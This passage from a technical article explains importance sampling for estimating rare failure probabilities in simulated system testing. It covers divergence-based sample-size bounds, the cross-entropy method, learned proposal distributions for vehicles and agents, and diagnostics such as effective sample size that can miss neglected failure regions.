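The study also had a different purpose. Under European aviation guidance, developers should show that their test data are representative, so Stefani and colleagues want q to be close to p. They rate a divergence below 0.05 as excellent, below 0.15 as good, and 0.5 or above as a fail. An importance distribution is supposed to differ from p, and a good one can be far above the failing threshold. The q with mean 4 in the gust example has an overall divergence of 8 nats. The robot distribution that matched p on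 safe floors but almost never drew oil has a divergence of 0.0503, which counts as good on this scale, yet it needs about 150 times as many tests as direct Monte Carlo.

### Bounding the failure-conditioned divergence

A tester who can't calculate L_A may still be able to limit it. If no failure has a weight above B, the average log-weight over failures is at most log B, and

L_A ≤ log(B/P(A)).

For gusts of 4 or more, the largest weight of a failure is e⁻⁸, and the upper bound on the divergence is 2.36 nats, while the true value is 1.46. The critical sample size is at least the average number of tests per failure, which can be estimated from a short trial run. Half of the tests fail in this example, so the critical sample size is between 2 and 10.6, and its true value is 4.3.

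The upper bound contains P(A), but any lower limit on the risk can replace it. If the tester knows only that the risk is at least one in a million, the bound on the critical sample size becomes 335. The bound also requires a value of B that holds for every failure, including those nobody has thought of. Drawing half of the tests from p guarantees that no weight exceeds 2, so B = 2 always works. The critical sample size is then at most 2/P(A), which is twice that of direct Monte Carlo.

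Some engineering problems allow a direct approximation. Li and colleagues assume normal parameters and a single most likely failure, which engineers call the design point. A tester can look for it by optimisation instead of random testing if the simulator supplies gradients. Let z be its distance from the centre of p in standard deviations, and let q be p shifted to that point. If the boundary of the failure set is flat, their expansion reduces to

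L_A ≈ log(z√(2π)) − 1,

so the critical sample size is about 0.92z. This gives 3.7 for z = 4 and 7.4 for z = 8, where the exact values are 4.3 and 7.7. For a curved boundary, each direction along it adds

½ [ log(1 − κ) + κ/(1 − κ) ],

where κ is 0 if the boundary is flat in that direction and approaches 1 if it bends like a sphere around the centre of p. Ten directions with κ = 0.5 multiply the critical sample size by about 4.6. The formula says nothing about P(A) because the expansion already includes an approximation of it. Li and colleagues warn that it is hard to verify in high dimensions that there is only one dominant failure point.

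A pilot set of failures gives an estimate of the divergence instead of a bound. If the failures come from p, for example from incident records, the tester averages log(p/q) over them. With 20 recorded gust failures, the standard error is 0.86/√20, or about 0.19 nats, which is accurate enough for planning. Collecting 20 failures by direct Monte Carlo would take about 630,000 tests, so the method is practical only if the records already exist or a faster simulator can supply the failures.

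Pilot failures drawn from q are easier to get, but the tester must weight them, and they can't represent failures that q misses. In the two-sided gust example with q at mean 4, the tester would find only positive gusts in a pilot run and so would estimate the critical sample size as 4.3 instead of 47 million.

### When the nominal distribution is wrong

All of these calculations assume that p is the distribution of conditions in use. If those conditions follow some other distribution p*, the estimate still converges to the risk under p, and neither more tests nor a smaller L_A will correct the error.

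Even a small error in p can matter. Suppose p assumes that gusts have a standard deviation of 1, but the true value is 1.1. Then D(p*||p) is only 0.01 nats, but the probability of a gust of 4 or more rises more than fourfold, from 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.38 × 10⁻⁴. A tester who fitted p to 100 recorded gusts could easily make this error, because a standard deviation estimated from 100 records has a standard error of about 7%.

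In the worst case, even a small divergence allows a large error in the modelled failure risk. The overall divergence is at least as large as the divergence between two coins that land on "fail" with the real and modelled failure probabilities. If the modelled risk is 1 in 100,000 and the divergence is 0.01 nats, the real risk could be as high as about 0.0023, more than 200 times the modelled one. A close overall fit between the model and the records is therefore weak evidence about a rare failure. The risk estimate depends on the fit in the part of the distribution where the system fails, and records of ordinary use contain few examples from that part.

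The nominal distribution may also be a guess. Stefani and colleagues chose theirs by expert judgement, including a broad normal distribution for the relative altitude of two aircraft. They acknowledge that realistic encounters cluster at small relative altitudes, which partly explains why this parameter failed their test. A large divergence can mean that the nominal distribution is wrong, even if the test data are reasonable.

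Correcting p does not always require new tests. If the tester has stored the conditions and result of each test, they can replace the weights p(x)/q(x) with p*(x)/q(x), where p* is the corrected distribution, and average again. In the gust example, the critical sample size is 3.7 for p* and 4.3 for p, so the same few hundred tests are enough for both. Reweighting works only if q covers the failures that matter under p*. The tester also has to recalculate the error bounds with the new weights.

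Wiesbrock makes the same correction for the dogs and cats. Without weights, the tester with 10% dogs reports an accuracy of 94% and the one with 90% dogs reports 86%, while the accuracy on the German mix is 90.7%. Both testers can recover that figure, apart from sampling error, by weighting each class by its real share, provided their tests include every class in the real mix.

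## How can testers find a sampling distribution with a small divergence?

The ideal importance distribution, p_A, has a critical sample size of one, but using it requires already knowing P(A). The tester instead picks a family of distributions that are easy to draw from and have a known formula, then looks for the member q with the smallest L_A = D(p_A||q).

### The cross-entropy method

Only one part of L_A depends on q:

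L_A = (average of log p_A under p_A) − (average of log q under p_A).

The second average, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy. Testers minimise it by choosing the q that makes a set of failures most probable, which is an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit. *Optimal projection for parametric importance sampling in high dimensions* (El Masri, Morio and Simatos, 2024) explains that for normal distributions, the best q has the mean and covariance of p_A. For coins, the best q is the coin whose probability of heads equals the average share of heads among failures. In the earlier example of 90 or more heads in 100 tosses, that probability is 0.9012.

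At the start, the tester has no failures to fit a sampling distribution to. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed for rare-event simulation, reaches failures in stages. It needs a score for how close each test came to failing, such as the shortest time to collision during a drive. The method also works for general optimisation, and *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, by de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, covers both uses.

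1. Start with q = p.
2. Draw tests from the current q, rank them by score and set a level that only the most dangerous 10% or so exceed. If this level lies beyond the real failure limit, use the failure limit instead.
3. Weight each test above the level by p/q and fit a new q to these weighted tests.
4. Repeat until the level reaches the failure limit, then estimate P(A) with fresh tests from the last q.

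The table shows each step of the method for the gust example, where p is standard normal and the system fails at 4 or more. The family contains all normal distributions with variance 1, so only the mean can change. The figures assume a very large number of tests.

| Round | Mean of q | Level | New mean | Critical sample size with the new mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.76 | 89 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 3.04 | 3.32 | 6.3 |
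| 3 | 3.32 | 4 | 4.23 | 4.2 |

In the second round, q has mean 1.76 and a tenth of its tests exceed 3.04. A gust of 3.2 has a weight of 0.017 and one of 4.2 has a weight of 0.0029, so the milder gust counts almost six times as much in the fit. The plain average of the gusts above 3.04 is 3.51, but their weighted average is 3.32, which is also the average gust above 3.04 under p. In the third round, the level exceeded by a tenth of the tests would be 4.60, which is above the failure limit of 4, so the limit is used instead.

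The search takes three rounds of 1,000 tests, and the final estimate needs about 450 more for a relative standard error of 10%. Direct Monte Carlo would need 3.2 million tests to reach the same error.

The mean that minimises the variance of the estimate is 4.12, close to the 4.23 that minimises the divergence. For a failure limit of 8, the gap shrinks from 0.11 to 0.06. Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein report that the two choices generally get closer as the event becomes rarer.

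That agreement no longer holds if the tester also fits the variance. In the earlier gust example, matching both the mean and the variance of the failures lowers L_A but makes the variance of the estimate infinite. Lorek and colleagues prove that this hazard is general, because the variance of the fitted normal distribution shrinks towards zero in any direction in which the failures crowd together as they become rarer. To prevent this, they use the half-variance limit described earlier as a floor for every fitted covariance.

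### Forward and reverse divergence

Some methods minimise the reverse divergence, D(q||p_A), because tests from q are easy to draw. This divergence is infinite if q can produce a safe test, so Lorek and colleagues replace the sharp cutoff between failure and safety with a smooth transition.

The reverse divergence also ignores failures that q never produces, since they don't enter an average over q. Suppose q copies p_A on part of the failure set and leaves out failures that carry a share s of the risk. On the part that remains, q is p_A/(1 − s), and

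D(q||p_A) = log(1/(1 − s)).

Leaving out half the risk costs only 0.69 nats, and leaving out 90% costs 2.3. The forward divergence D(p_A||q) is infinite in both cases.

In the example where gusts beyond 4 in either direction cause failure, minimising the forward divergence therefore favours distributions that cover both sides. How well they cover both sides depends on the family of distributions being searched.

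| Family | Member with the lowest L_A | Critical sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | mean 0, which is p itself | 15,800 |
| Normal, any standard deviation | mean 0, standard deviation 4.2 | 14 |
| Equal mixture of two normals, standard deviation 1 | means of −4.23 and 4.23 | 4.2 |

The wide normal distribution in the second row puts two thirds of its tests on safe gusts, but about 1,750 tests are still enough for a 10% standard error. The q that covered one side, by contrast, had a critical sample size of 47 million.

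The forward divergence offers this protection only if the fitted failures come from every region. If the tests in one round fall mostly in one region, the next q moves towards that region and finds even fewer failures in the others. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports this problem with a simulated pendulum that can fall left or right. The paper's cross-entropy baseline pushed the pendulum in only one direction. Over ten trials, its estimates averaged 54% below the true risk, but they looked very stable because their spread was only 5 percentage points.

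The forward fit can do worse than the reverse fit in high dimensions, because it weights each failure and a few large weights can dominate the fit. In two of Lorek and colleagues' benchmarks, with 62 and 100 random parameters, estimates from forward fits varied widely between runs, and reverse fits were the best of the older methods.

### Many parameters

Fitting a full covariance matrix takes many failures, so it helps to know which parts of it matter. If the nominal parameters are independent standard normals and the failures have variance v in some direction, then fitting that variance instead of leaving it at 1 lowers L_A by

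½(v − 1 − log v).

For the gusts, v is 0.047 and the saving is 1.05 nats. A direction with v = 0.9 saves only 0.003 nats, so ignoring 50 such directions loses 0.13 nats in total. El Masri and colleagues prove that the best few directions are the eigenvectors of the failures' covariance matrix for which this saving is largest. In practice they usually keep one or two directions. They collected the failures for their experiments by direct sampling and did not count those samples in the comparison.

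In their 2023 paper, Beh and colleagues ask how many tests the fitting stage needs as the number of parameters, d, grows. They assume normal parameters and a failure probability that stays above some fixed positive value. Their conditions on the number of fitting tests are as follows:

- For a normal q with a full covariance matrix, it has to grow faster than d².
- For a normal q with fitted variances in r directions, it has to grow faster than r·d, provided the tester chose the directions independently of the fitting tests.
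- For the cross-entropy method, it has to grow faster than some power of d that the proof doesn't specify.

If the condition holds, the number of tests for the final estimate no longer has to grow exponentially with d. Any number that increases without limit is enough, however slowly. These conditions are sufficient, but only the d² condition has evidence that it is also necessary. For the cross-entropy method, the argument suggests a power of d of at least 8, or 39 trillion tests for 50 parameters. Beh and colleagues expect that a better proof could lower this power.

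The assumption about the failure probability excludes the rare failures that importance sampling is for. Beh and colleagues prove that, as P(A) tends to zero, at least one of D(p||q) and D(p_A||q) grows without limit for the best normal q. The one that grows may be the overall divergence, D(p||q), which is harmless. For the gusts, the best normal q has an overall divergence of about 200 nats and a failure-conditioned divergence, D(p_A||q), of 0.38 nats. Their work therefore leaves open how many tests rare failures need in high dimensions.

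### Shaping the distribution to the failure boundary

A tester who can compute gradients of the simulator can skip the staged search and move the mean of q straight to the likeliest failure. For normal parameters this is the same as exponential tilting, which multiplies p(x) by an exponential function of x and rescales the result. In October 2026, Li and colleagues worked out exactly how this choice behaves when failures are rare because the noise is small. Every parameter has variance ε, the failure boundary stays where it is, and ε shrinks towards zero. They prove that

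L_A = ½ log(1/ε) + constant + terms that vanish with ε,

so the critical sample size grows as ε^(−1/2). Reducing the noise variance to a hundredth multiplies it by 10. That is slow compared with direct Monte Carlo, whose cost grows exponentially in 1/ε, but it never levels off.

The growth occurs because tests drawn from the shifted normal distribution spread about √ε to either side of the boundary, while nearly all of the real risk lies within about ε beyond it. Only a fraction of about √ε of the tests therefore falls in that region.

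The result requires a single most likely failure and a score that has three derivatives and a non-zero gradient there. The failure boundary must also curve less sharply at that point than a sphere around the centre of p. The corresponding result for the variance further requires that the most likely failure is the closest failure to its own mirror image on the far side of the centre, and that the boundary's curvature κ is below ½ in every direction, on a scale where 0 is flat and 1 matches the sphere.

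For a flat boundary, the ratio of the critical sample size to the variance-based one is 2/e, as mentioned earlier, because of how the weights of failures are distributed. Deep in the tail, the scaled weight of a failure is W·U, where W is the largest scaled weight and U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under p_A. The average of U is ½, so the variance formula gives about W/2 tests for a relative standard error of 100%. The average of log U is −1, so the critical sample size is W/e. The ratio is therefore 2/e, or 0.74. Curvature can only lower it. With κ = 0.4 in ten directions, the ratio is 0.085, so the variance-based size is about 12 times the critical one.

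Li and colleagues then replace the normal distribution with a distribution shaped to fit the boundary. They approximate the boundary near the most likely failure by a parabola and draw a position along it from a normal distribution corrected for curvature. They draw the depth beyond the parabola from an exponential distribution, because real failures thin out exponentially with depth. They place a small share of the tests, proportional to √ε, on the near side of the parabola, where the true boundary may lie. For this q, L_A shrinks in proportion to √ε and the critical sample size tends to one.

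The gust example shows how large the gain can be. Let q be 4 plus an exponentially distributed amount with mean ¼. The divergence L_A is then 0.006 nats, and a single test gives a relative standard error of about 10%. The normal distribution with mean 4 needs 451 tests to reach the same error. But this q relies on the limit being exactly 4. If the system really fails from 3.9 upwards, the estimate misses a third of the risk. The share of tests on the near side of the parabola guards against this kind of error.

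Li and colleagues simulated a two-variable random process with 4,000 normal inputs, at noise levels that gave failure probabilities from 0.19 to 5 × 10⁻²⁰³. With 100,000 runs at each level, the relative error with the shifted normal distribution grew as the noise fell, while the error with the shaped distribution shrank. They caution that the shifted distribution can do worse than direct Monte Carlo if the point they start from is not the dominant failure.

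### Keeping a share of nominal tests

A tester can insure against a badly chosen distribution q₁ by drawing a share a of the tests from p:

q = a·p + (1 − a)·q₁.

This is a defensive mixture, the earlier method for capping the weights. With the cap at 1/a, the critical sample size is at most 1/a times that of direct Monte Carlo. For a rare failure, the same limit applies to the number of tests needed for a given standard error.

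If q₁ is good, the mixture q needs few extra tests. Because q is at least (1 − a)·q₁ everywhere, its critical sample size is at most 1/(1 − a) times that of q₁, or 1.11 times for a = 0.1. In the one-sided gust example with q₁ centred at 4, a 10% standard error takes 512 tests with the mixture, compared with 451 with q₁ alone.

If gusts in both directions cause failure, the same mixture needs about 7.9 million tests, compared with 1.6 million for direct Monte Carlo and 10^17 for q₁ alone. That is about five times as many as direct Monte Carlo, within the guaranteed factor of 10. The failures that q₁ neglects still take many tests to find, because they turn up only in the tenth of the tests drawn from the nominal distribution.

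Lorek and colleagues compared this insurance with their floor on the covariance on a two-dimensional problem with two failure regions and a risk of 4.8 in a million. Over 20 runs of 100,000 tests each, a mixture with a = 0.1 gave estimates with a relative spread of 7.5%. The same kind of fit gave a spread of 1.8% when it used the covariance floor instead. The floor lets every part of q move towards the failures. It guarantees a finite variance, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on how much worse the estimates can be than those from direct Monte Carlo.

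### Learned distributions for vehicles and agents

For a complex system, the tester can train a model to learn where failures occur. Researchers have done this for simulated vehicles, robots and aircraft, and for language models.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used weaker versions of the system under test to learn which starting conditions were risky. Their simulated humanoid fell only once in about 110,000 episodes, too rarely to learn from, but earlier versions from the same training run had fallen far more often. They trained a neural network on data from those versions to predict the chance of failure given the starting conditions. To draw a test, they sampled a starting condition from p and accepted it with a probability that rose with the predicted risk. Rejected conditions took almost no computation because the simulator never ran them.

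This method took 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's risk to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for direct Monte Carlo. For a simulated racing car that could hit a wall, it took 750 episodes instead of 11,000. The method relies on the final system failing in ways related to how its predecessors failed. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest also running direct Monte Carlo and using its estimate if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the number of episodes.

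Uesato and colleagues' tester chose only the starting condition x. The rest of the episode was random, so the same x could lead to failure in one episode and not in another. Let r(x) be the probability that an episode starting from x ends in failure. L_A is lowest when q is proportional to p(x)·r(x), but they show that the variance is lowest when q is proportional to p(x)·√r(x).

The two can differ greatly. Suppose 1% of starting conditions fail with probability 0.1 and the rest with probability 1 in 100,000. The first q has a critical sample size of 11, but its variance equals that of direct Monte Carlo, so a 10% standard error takes 99,000 tests. The second q needs 3,800 tests for the same standard error. Tests drawn from the first q almost never use the safer conditions, which account for 1% of the risk, so the rare failures there get enormous weights. A tester who doesn't mind missing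 that 1% could stop after about 1,000 tests from the first q.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied the cross-entropy method to a self-driving car among five other cars on a simulated Californian motorway. About 500 random quantities described each test, including the cars' positions and speeds and 404 weights of the neural network that drove the other cars. To keep the importance weights stable, the researchers let the mean of each network weight move by no more than 0.01.

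The learned distribution produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous encounters as p and reduced the variance by a factor of 2 to 16. For the rarest event, with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, the standard error after 100,000 tests was 0.9 in 100,000, compared with 1.4 in 100,000 for direct Monte Carlo. The most common event, with a probability of about 2 in 1,000, showed no improvement.

These comparisons leave out the tests used to learn the distribution. O'Kelly and colleagues used 500,000 tests (100 rounds of 5,000) for learning and another 100,000 for the estimate. Using all 600,000 as direct tests would have given a standard error of about 0.45 in 100,000, half that of the estimate from the learned distribution. A second experiment, with a car that steered by camera images, used 20,000 tests for learning and 50,000 for the estimate. In that experiment, importance sampling did better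 than direct testing even when the learning tests were counted.

Both studies fixed the bias before each run began. Delecki and colleagues instead let it depend on what happens during the run. At every step, a neural network takes the current state as input and outputs the mean and covariance of the next disturbance. As in the earlier example of pedestrians near crossings, q can then bias the disturbances only when this is likely to cause a failure, which keeps the overall divergence down. In tests of an F-16 fighter's ground collision avoidance system, the network learned to distort the measured roll angle just before the aircraft should pull up.

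They fit the network by minimising the forward divergence to a smoothed version of p_A. A Markov chain supplies approximate failures for the fit. It keeps a set of runs and may replace one with a new run from q, with a probability that depends on the ratio of their weights. The table lists the average size of the relative error over ten trials of 50,000 tests. The new method's estimate pools the tests from every stage of learning, so learning requires no extra tests.

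| System | Failure probability | Steps | Direct Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | State-dependent q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 200 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The cross-entropy baseline applied the same bias in every state, and it did worse than direct Monte Carlo on the F-16. Delecki and colleagues suggest that its distribution either missed some failures or had to be so wide that the weights became large.

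Lorek and colleagues use mixtures of up to 20 normal distributions, so that different components can cover different kinds of failure. Their method first approaches the failures through rising levels, as in the cross-entropy method but without weights. It then refits the mixture with weights, keeping every covariance above the floor. They tried it on seven problems with 2 to 100 parameters and failure probabilities between 5 in a million and 4 in 1,000. They ran each method 20 times per problem, with 100,000 tests per estimate.

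The first stage alone gave zero or no usable number in 99 of 140 runs without the floor, and in none with it. Much of that reliability seems to come from the floor, because older divergence-fitting methods with the same floor didn't fail either. On three of the four problems with ten or more parameters, the best of these older methods had a slightly to moderately smaller spread than the new two-stage mixture. Lorek and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture with a limited number of components can miss a failure region. If none of a tester's 100,000 tests reach that region, the estimate leaves out its failures, even if the variance is finite.

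## How can a tester tell that too few tests have been run?

A tester usually decides whether to stop by looking at the standard error, which is computed from the spread of the weighted results in the same run. This check can pass much too early, because if the estimate is too low because the largest weights have not turned up yet, the standard error is also too small.

### The variance check

For tests x_1 to x_n, the estimated variance of Î is

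v = (1/n²) Σ f(x_i)² w(x_i)² − Î²/n,

and the tester stops once v falls below some tolerance ε. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this can happen however far the estimate is from the truth. For any p and q, and any f with ‖f‖ at most 1, there is a number of tests

n ≤ ε^(−2) · 2^(1 + ε^(−3))

at which v is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This limit depends only on the tolerance, but the number of tests needed for a good estimate can be as large as one likes.

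For ε = 0.1, the probability is 60% and the limit is about 2.14 × 10^303. Chatterjee and Diaconis don't know whether a more reasonable limit is possible. (One test satisfies the statement trivially, because v is then always zero. The n in their proof is above 1/ε², or 100 tests here.)

The limit is so large because of how the proof finds n. The average weight under q is 1, and this equals the area under the curve of P_q(w ≥ t) against t. The proof divides the area beyond t = 1 into pieces at t = 2, 4, 8 and so on. The first 1,001 pieces have a total area of at most 1, so at least one has an area of 1/1,001 or less. That piece contains a level t that the weights exceed so rarely that, with probability at least 1 − 3ε, all the weights in a run of about t/ε² tests stay below it. In such a run, v is at most ε² times the average of f²w, and by Markov's inequality this bound reaches ε with probability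 at most ε. The limit includes 2^1001 because the right piece may be the last of the 1,001, which ends at t = 2^1001.

In practice, the check can fail after far fewer tests. Chatterjee and Diaconis ran up to a million tests of the earlier 100-toss example, in which q is a fair coin and p is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small throughout and did not reflect the actual error. The table uses exact binomial probabilities to show why. It covers the same campaigns as the earlier table, the majority in which the highest numbers of heads never appear.

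| Tests | Actual error | Estimated standard error | Estimated standard error / estimate | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.88 | 0.12 | about 100% | 187 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 61% | 53 |
| 3,700 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 54% | 27 |
| 180,000 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 24% | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 18% | 1.7 |

With a tolerance of 0.1 on v, most campaigns of 80 tests would pass. But dividing the standard error by the estimate gives a useful warning here, because the result, 61%, is clearly too high. The theorem covers only the undivided version. Chatterjee and Diaconis think the divided versions, which are more common in practice, may have the same flaw, but they have no proof.

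For a rare failure, the tester has to divide anyway, because only the relative error matters.

### Estimating the divergence from the same run

A tester could also estimate L from the weights and compare exp(L) with n. Chatterjee and Diaconis expect this to fail too, because the estimate of L also comes from importance sampling and depends on the same missing weights.

In the coin example, the tester would average w log w over the tests. In the campaigns of 1,000 tests that never reach 68 heads, this average is about 1.04 nats, which suggests a critical sample size of 3. The true values are 8.23 nats and 3,700 tests.

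A tester who scales the weights to sum to 1 cannot detect a shortage of tests by comparing the estimated critical sample size with the number of tests already run, n. By Sanz-Alonso's argument, the estimated divergence is then at most log n, so the estimated critical sample size never exceeds n.

### The share of the largest weight

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a check based on the largest weight's share of the sum of all the weights in a run. The run is long enough if the expected value of this share is below a threshold such as 0.01. The tester estimates the expected value with an ordinary average over repeated runs, not with importance sampling. This average is reliable because the share always lies between 0 and 1.

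The reasoning behind it assumes that the log-weight is concentrated around L. Suppose n is well below exp(L), and let a be the weight that about one test in n exceeds, so the largest weight in the run is roughly a. The sum of the weights is then about n · P_p(w ≤ a). Since log a is below L, P_p(w ≤ a) is the probability of an unusually small weight under p, and most of it comes from weights just below a. Only a few tests in the run have weights that large, so the sum is a modest multiple of a, and the largest weight makes up a substantial share of it.

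In their simulations of the coin example, with 500 repetitions for each n, the largest result's share of the total weight was high in small samples and followed a much steadier curve than the standard error. After a million tests, the largest result is typically 74 heads, and its weight of 111,000 is still about 12% of the total. The expected share doesn't fall to 0.01 until after a billion tests, although about 280 million are enough for a 10% standard error.

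They also tried the check on a problem from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had estimated the number of paths that cross a 10 × 10 grid from corner to corner without visiting any point twice. The share was above 0.2 at 1,000 samples, began to fall noticeably around 10,000 and was tiny at 100,000.

The theory behind the check is weaker than these results. A small average error e guarantees a small share, but the proven bound on the share is a constant multiple of log log(1/e)/log(1/e). Even if the constant were 1, guaranteeing a share of at most 0.01 would require an average error of about 10^(−281). Chatterjee and Diaconis prove the converse, that a small share implies enough samples, only for certain large physical systems and only on the logarithmic scale.

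They give a counterexample themselves. Suppose q makes a million conditions equally likely, while p gives one of them about half of its probability and spreads the rest evenly over the others. The special condition then has a weight of about 500,000, and each of the others has a weight of about ½. A run of 1,000 tests misses the special condition 99.9% of the time. Every sampled weight is then about ½, so the largest share is 0.001 and the estimate of the constant 1 is about 0.5.

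For a failure probability, the weights of safe tests count as zero, so the tester has to run the system again in every repetition to find out which tests are safe. Repeating a 1,000-test campaign 500 times takes half a million tests. A tester who can run only one campaign gets a single value of the share, and Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues point out in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2024) that its reciprocal varies a great deal even in large samples.

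### Effective sample size

The most common check is the effective sample size,

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

which ranges from 1, when one test has all the weight, to n, when all the weights are equal. For a failure probability, the tester again sets the weights of safe tests to zero. In direct Monte Carlo, the effective sample size is then simply the number of failures.

It contains the same information as the relative standard error, because

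(estimated relative standard error)² = 1/(effective sample size) − 1/n.

In Owen's software project, quadrupling the duration of every task gave an effective sample size of only 4.9 from 10,000 runs, a clear warning that there were too few runs. Lengthening only the critical tasks gave an effective sample size of 7,470 from 200,000 runs, consistent with the standard error of about 1%. In the coin example, the effective sample size is about 3 after 1,000 tests, which is also a warning.

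The largest share, s, also limits the effective sample size, which must lie between 1/s and 1/s². *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026), a paper on the risk of large financial losses, reports both quantities.

Owen notes that the usual derivation of the effective sample size treats the weights as fixed numbers unrelated to the results, although both depend on the same draw. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) argue that the derivation needs so many assumptions that the formula is hardly a reasonable approximation of the effective sample size. According to *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021), the formula measures how unequal the weights are. A low value is therefore good evidence of trouble, but a high value shows only that the weights drawn so far are similar.

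### The shape of the tail

Vehtari and colleagues try to use the largest weights drawn so far to infer how much larger the undrawn ones may be. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for the upper tail of a distribution, to the largest 3√n weights, or to the largest fifth if that is fewer. Its shape parameter k describes how slowly the tail thins out. The variance of the weights is finite if k is below 0.5, and the mean is finite if k is below 1.

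Their method also replaces the largest weights with smoothed values from the fitted curve. For the smoothed estimate, their rule of thumb for the minimum number of tests is

10^(1/(1 − k)).

This gives 100 tests for k = 0.5, about 2,200 for k = 0.7 and 100,000 for k = 0.8. They recommend distrusting the estimate if the fitted k is above 0.7, or above the lower threshold of 1 − 1/log₁₀ n when n is below about 2,000.

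*importance sampling with infinite variance*, by the statistician Christian Robert, who blogs as Xi'an, gives an example of what the fit can add. He drew from an exponential distribution with mean 1 when the distribution of interest had mean 10. In one run he picked out, the largest share looked fine just before a very large weight appeared. He found the same problem with the effective sample size.

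The weight in this example is 0.1 · e^(0.9x), so its tail has exactly the Pareto form with k = 0.9. In a run of 100,000 tests, the fit uses about 950 weights and its standard error is about 0.06, so the fitted k would nearly always exceed 0.7. The rule of thumb gives ten billion as the number of tests needed. The critical sample size is only about 810, but it is a very poor guide here because the log-weight has a standard deviation of 9 nats.

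The fitted k can also be high when the weights have an upper limit. Vehtari and colleagues took 10,000 samples from a heavy-tailed Student distribution to estimate averages under a normal distribution, with 1 to 1,024 parameters. The weights always had an upper limit, but with 1,024 parameters it was about 2 × 10^77. By 128 parameters, only a few samples had non-negligible weight, and the fitted k indicated that there were too few samples even though the variance was finite.

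The fit works only if the weights already drawn resemble the start of the missing tail. Vehtari and colleagues accept that it would fail on the million-condition counterexample, but say they have not seen this behaviour in their simulations and applications, except with very small samples.

### Failures that never appear

System testing can easily produce a case like the counterexample. The table compares the system that fails for gusts beyond 4 in either direction with one that fails only for gusts of 4 or more. It shows what a tester would typically find after 10,000 tests of each, using a normal q centred at 4.

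| | Fails at 4 or more | Fails beyond 4 in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Estimated risk | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Estimated relative standard error | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Effective sample size | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Largest share | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Fitted Pareto shape | below 0 | below 0 |

The two systems behave differently only in gusts of −4 or below. The chance that any of 10,000 tests from q includes such a gust is about 6 in a trillion. If none does, both systems produce the same results and weights, so any check computed from them must give the same answer for both.

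*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* describes how the error in such a problem changes as tests are added. It falls at first, stays level until tests drawn from q begin to land on the neglected side, and then falls again. The error levels off at the neglected share of the risk, which is 50% here. If the downward limit were −5 instead of −4, it would level off at about 0.9%, which few testers would mind.

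An automated search for q can miss part of the failure region. Owen ran the cross-entropy method on two independent normal parameters, where the event was that either one exceeded 6. Over ten rounds of 1,000 tests, the search moved towards one of the two regions, and the estimate was about half the true probability.

Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, found the same effect in neural networks trained to sample from a given distribution. In a problem with 16 dimensions and eight separate clusters, a sampler that matched one cluster exactly had an effective sample size of 98% to 99.6% of n while missing 87% of the probability. Trained networks that had found two of the eight clusters scored 91% to 97%. Straying into improbable regions lowers a sampler's score, but a sampler that covers only a small region still scores high if it matches the distribution there perfectly.

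Xu also proves that the problem remains even if the tester can choose the test points freely. For any finite number of evaluations at finite precision, some other distribution looks the same at every point tried but has nearly all of its probability elsewhere. *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) similarly concludes that, for a related sampling method, checks based on the simulation's own output are not reliable in general.

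### Partial remedies

Evidence about neglected failures must come from outside q. The most direct source is a set of nominal tests, run separately or as part of a defensive mixture. In the two-sided gust example, 95,000 tests from p have a 95% chance of including at least one downward failure. That is far fewer than the 1.6 million tests that direct Monte Carlo needs to measure the risk to within 10%.

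The tester can then use the weight w(x) of each nominal failure to check whether q covers it. The condition of Beh and colleagues requires the number of tests n to be much larger than w(x)/P(A) for nearly all failures. This ratio is about 2 for an upward gust of 4.2 but about 10^15 for a downward gust of the same size, so a single failure of the second kind is enough to show that 10,000 tests from q are too few.

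A tester can also compare estimates from several importance distributions, but agreement between them can mislead. With one q centred at 4 and another at −4, each run gives about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is half the true risk. The tester should check where the failures lie, or pool the tests and weight them by the equal mixture of both distributions, which gives the correct 6.3 × 10⁻⁵.

Several distributions may also cover the same region. Mousavi and Elvira (2026) show in *Beyond Effective Sample Size* that the effective sample size can look adequate when this happens, and they propose a separate measure of how many of the distributions are distinct.

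A tester can also search for failures by running an optimiser from many starting points. Xu's version looks for peaks of the density and estimates how much probability the sampler has missed. On test problems, its estimates were within 0.001 of the known answers and took 2.7% of the computation needed to train the sampler. But it needs derivatives, which a plain record of failures and successes doesn't supply, and it can miss peaks that few starting points lead to. In one run with 32 starting points, it found four of eight peaks and its estimate was off by 0.29, but the amount of probability it had found didn't show that any peaks were missing.

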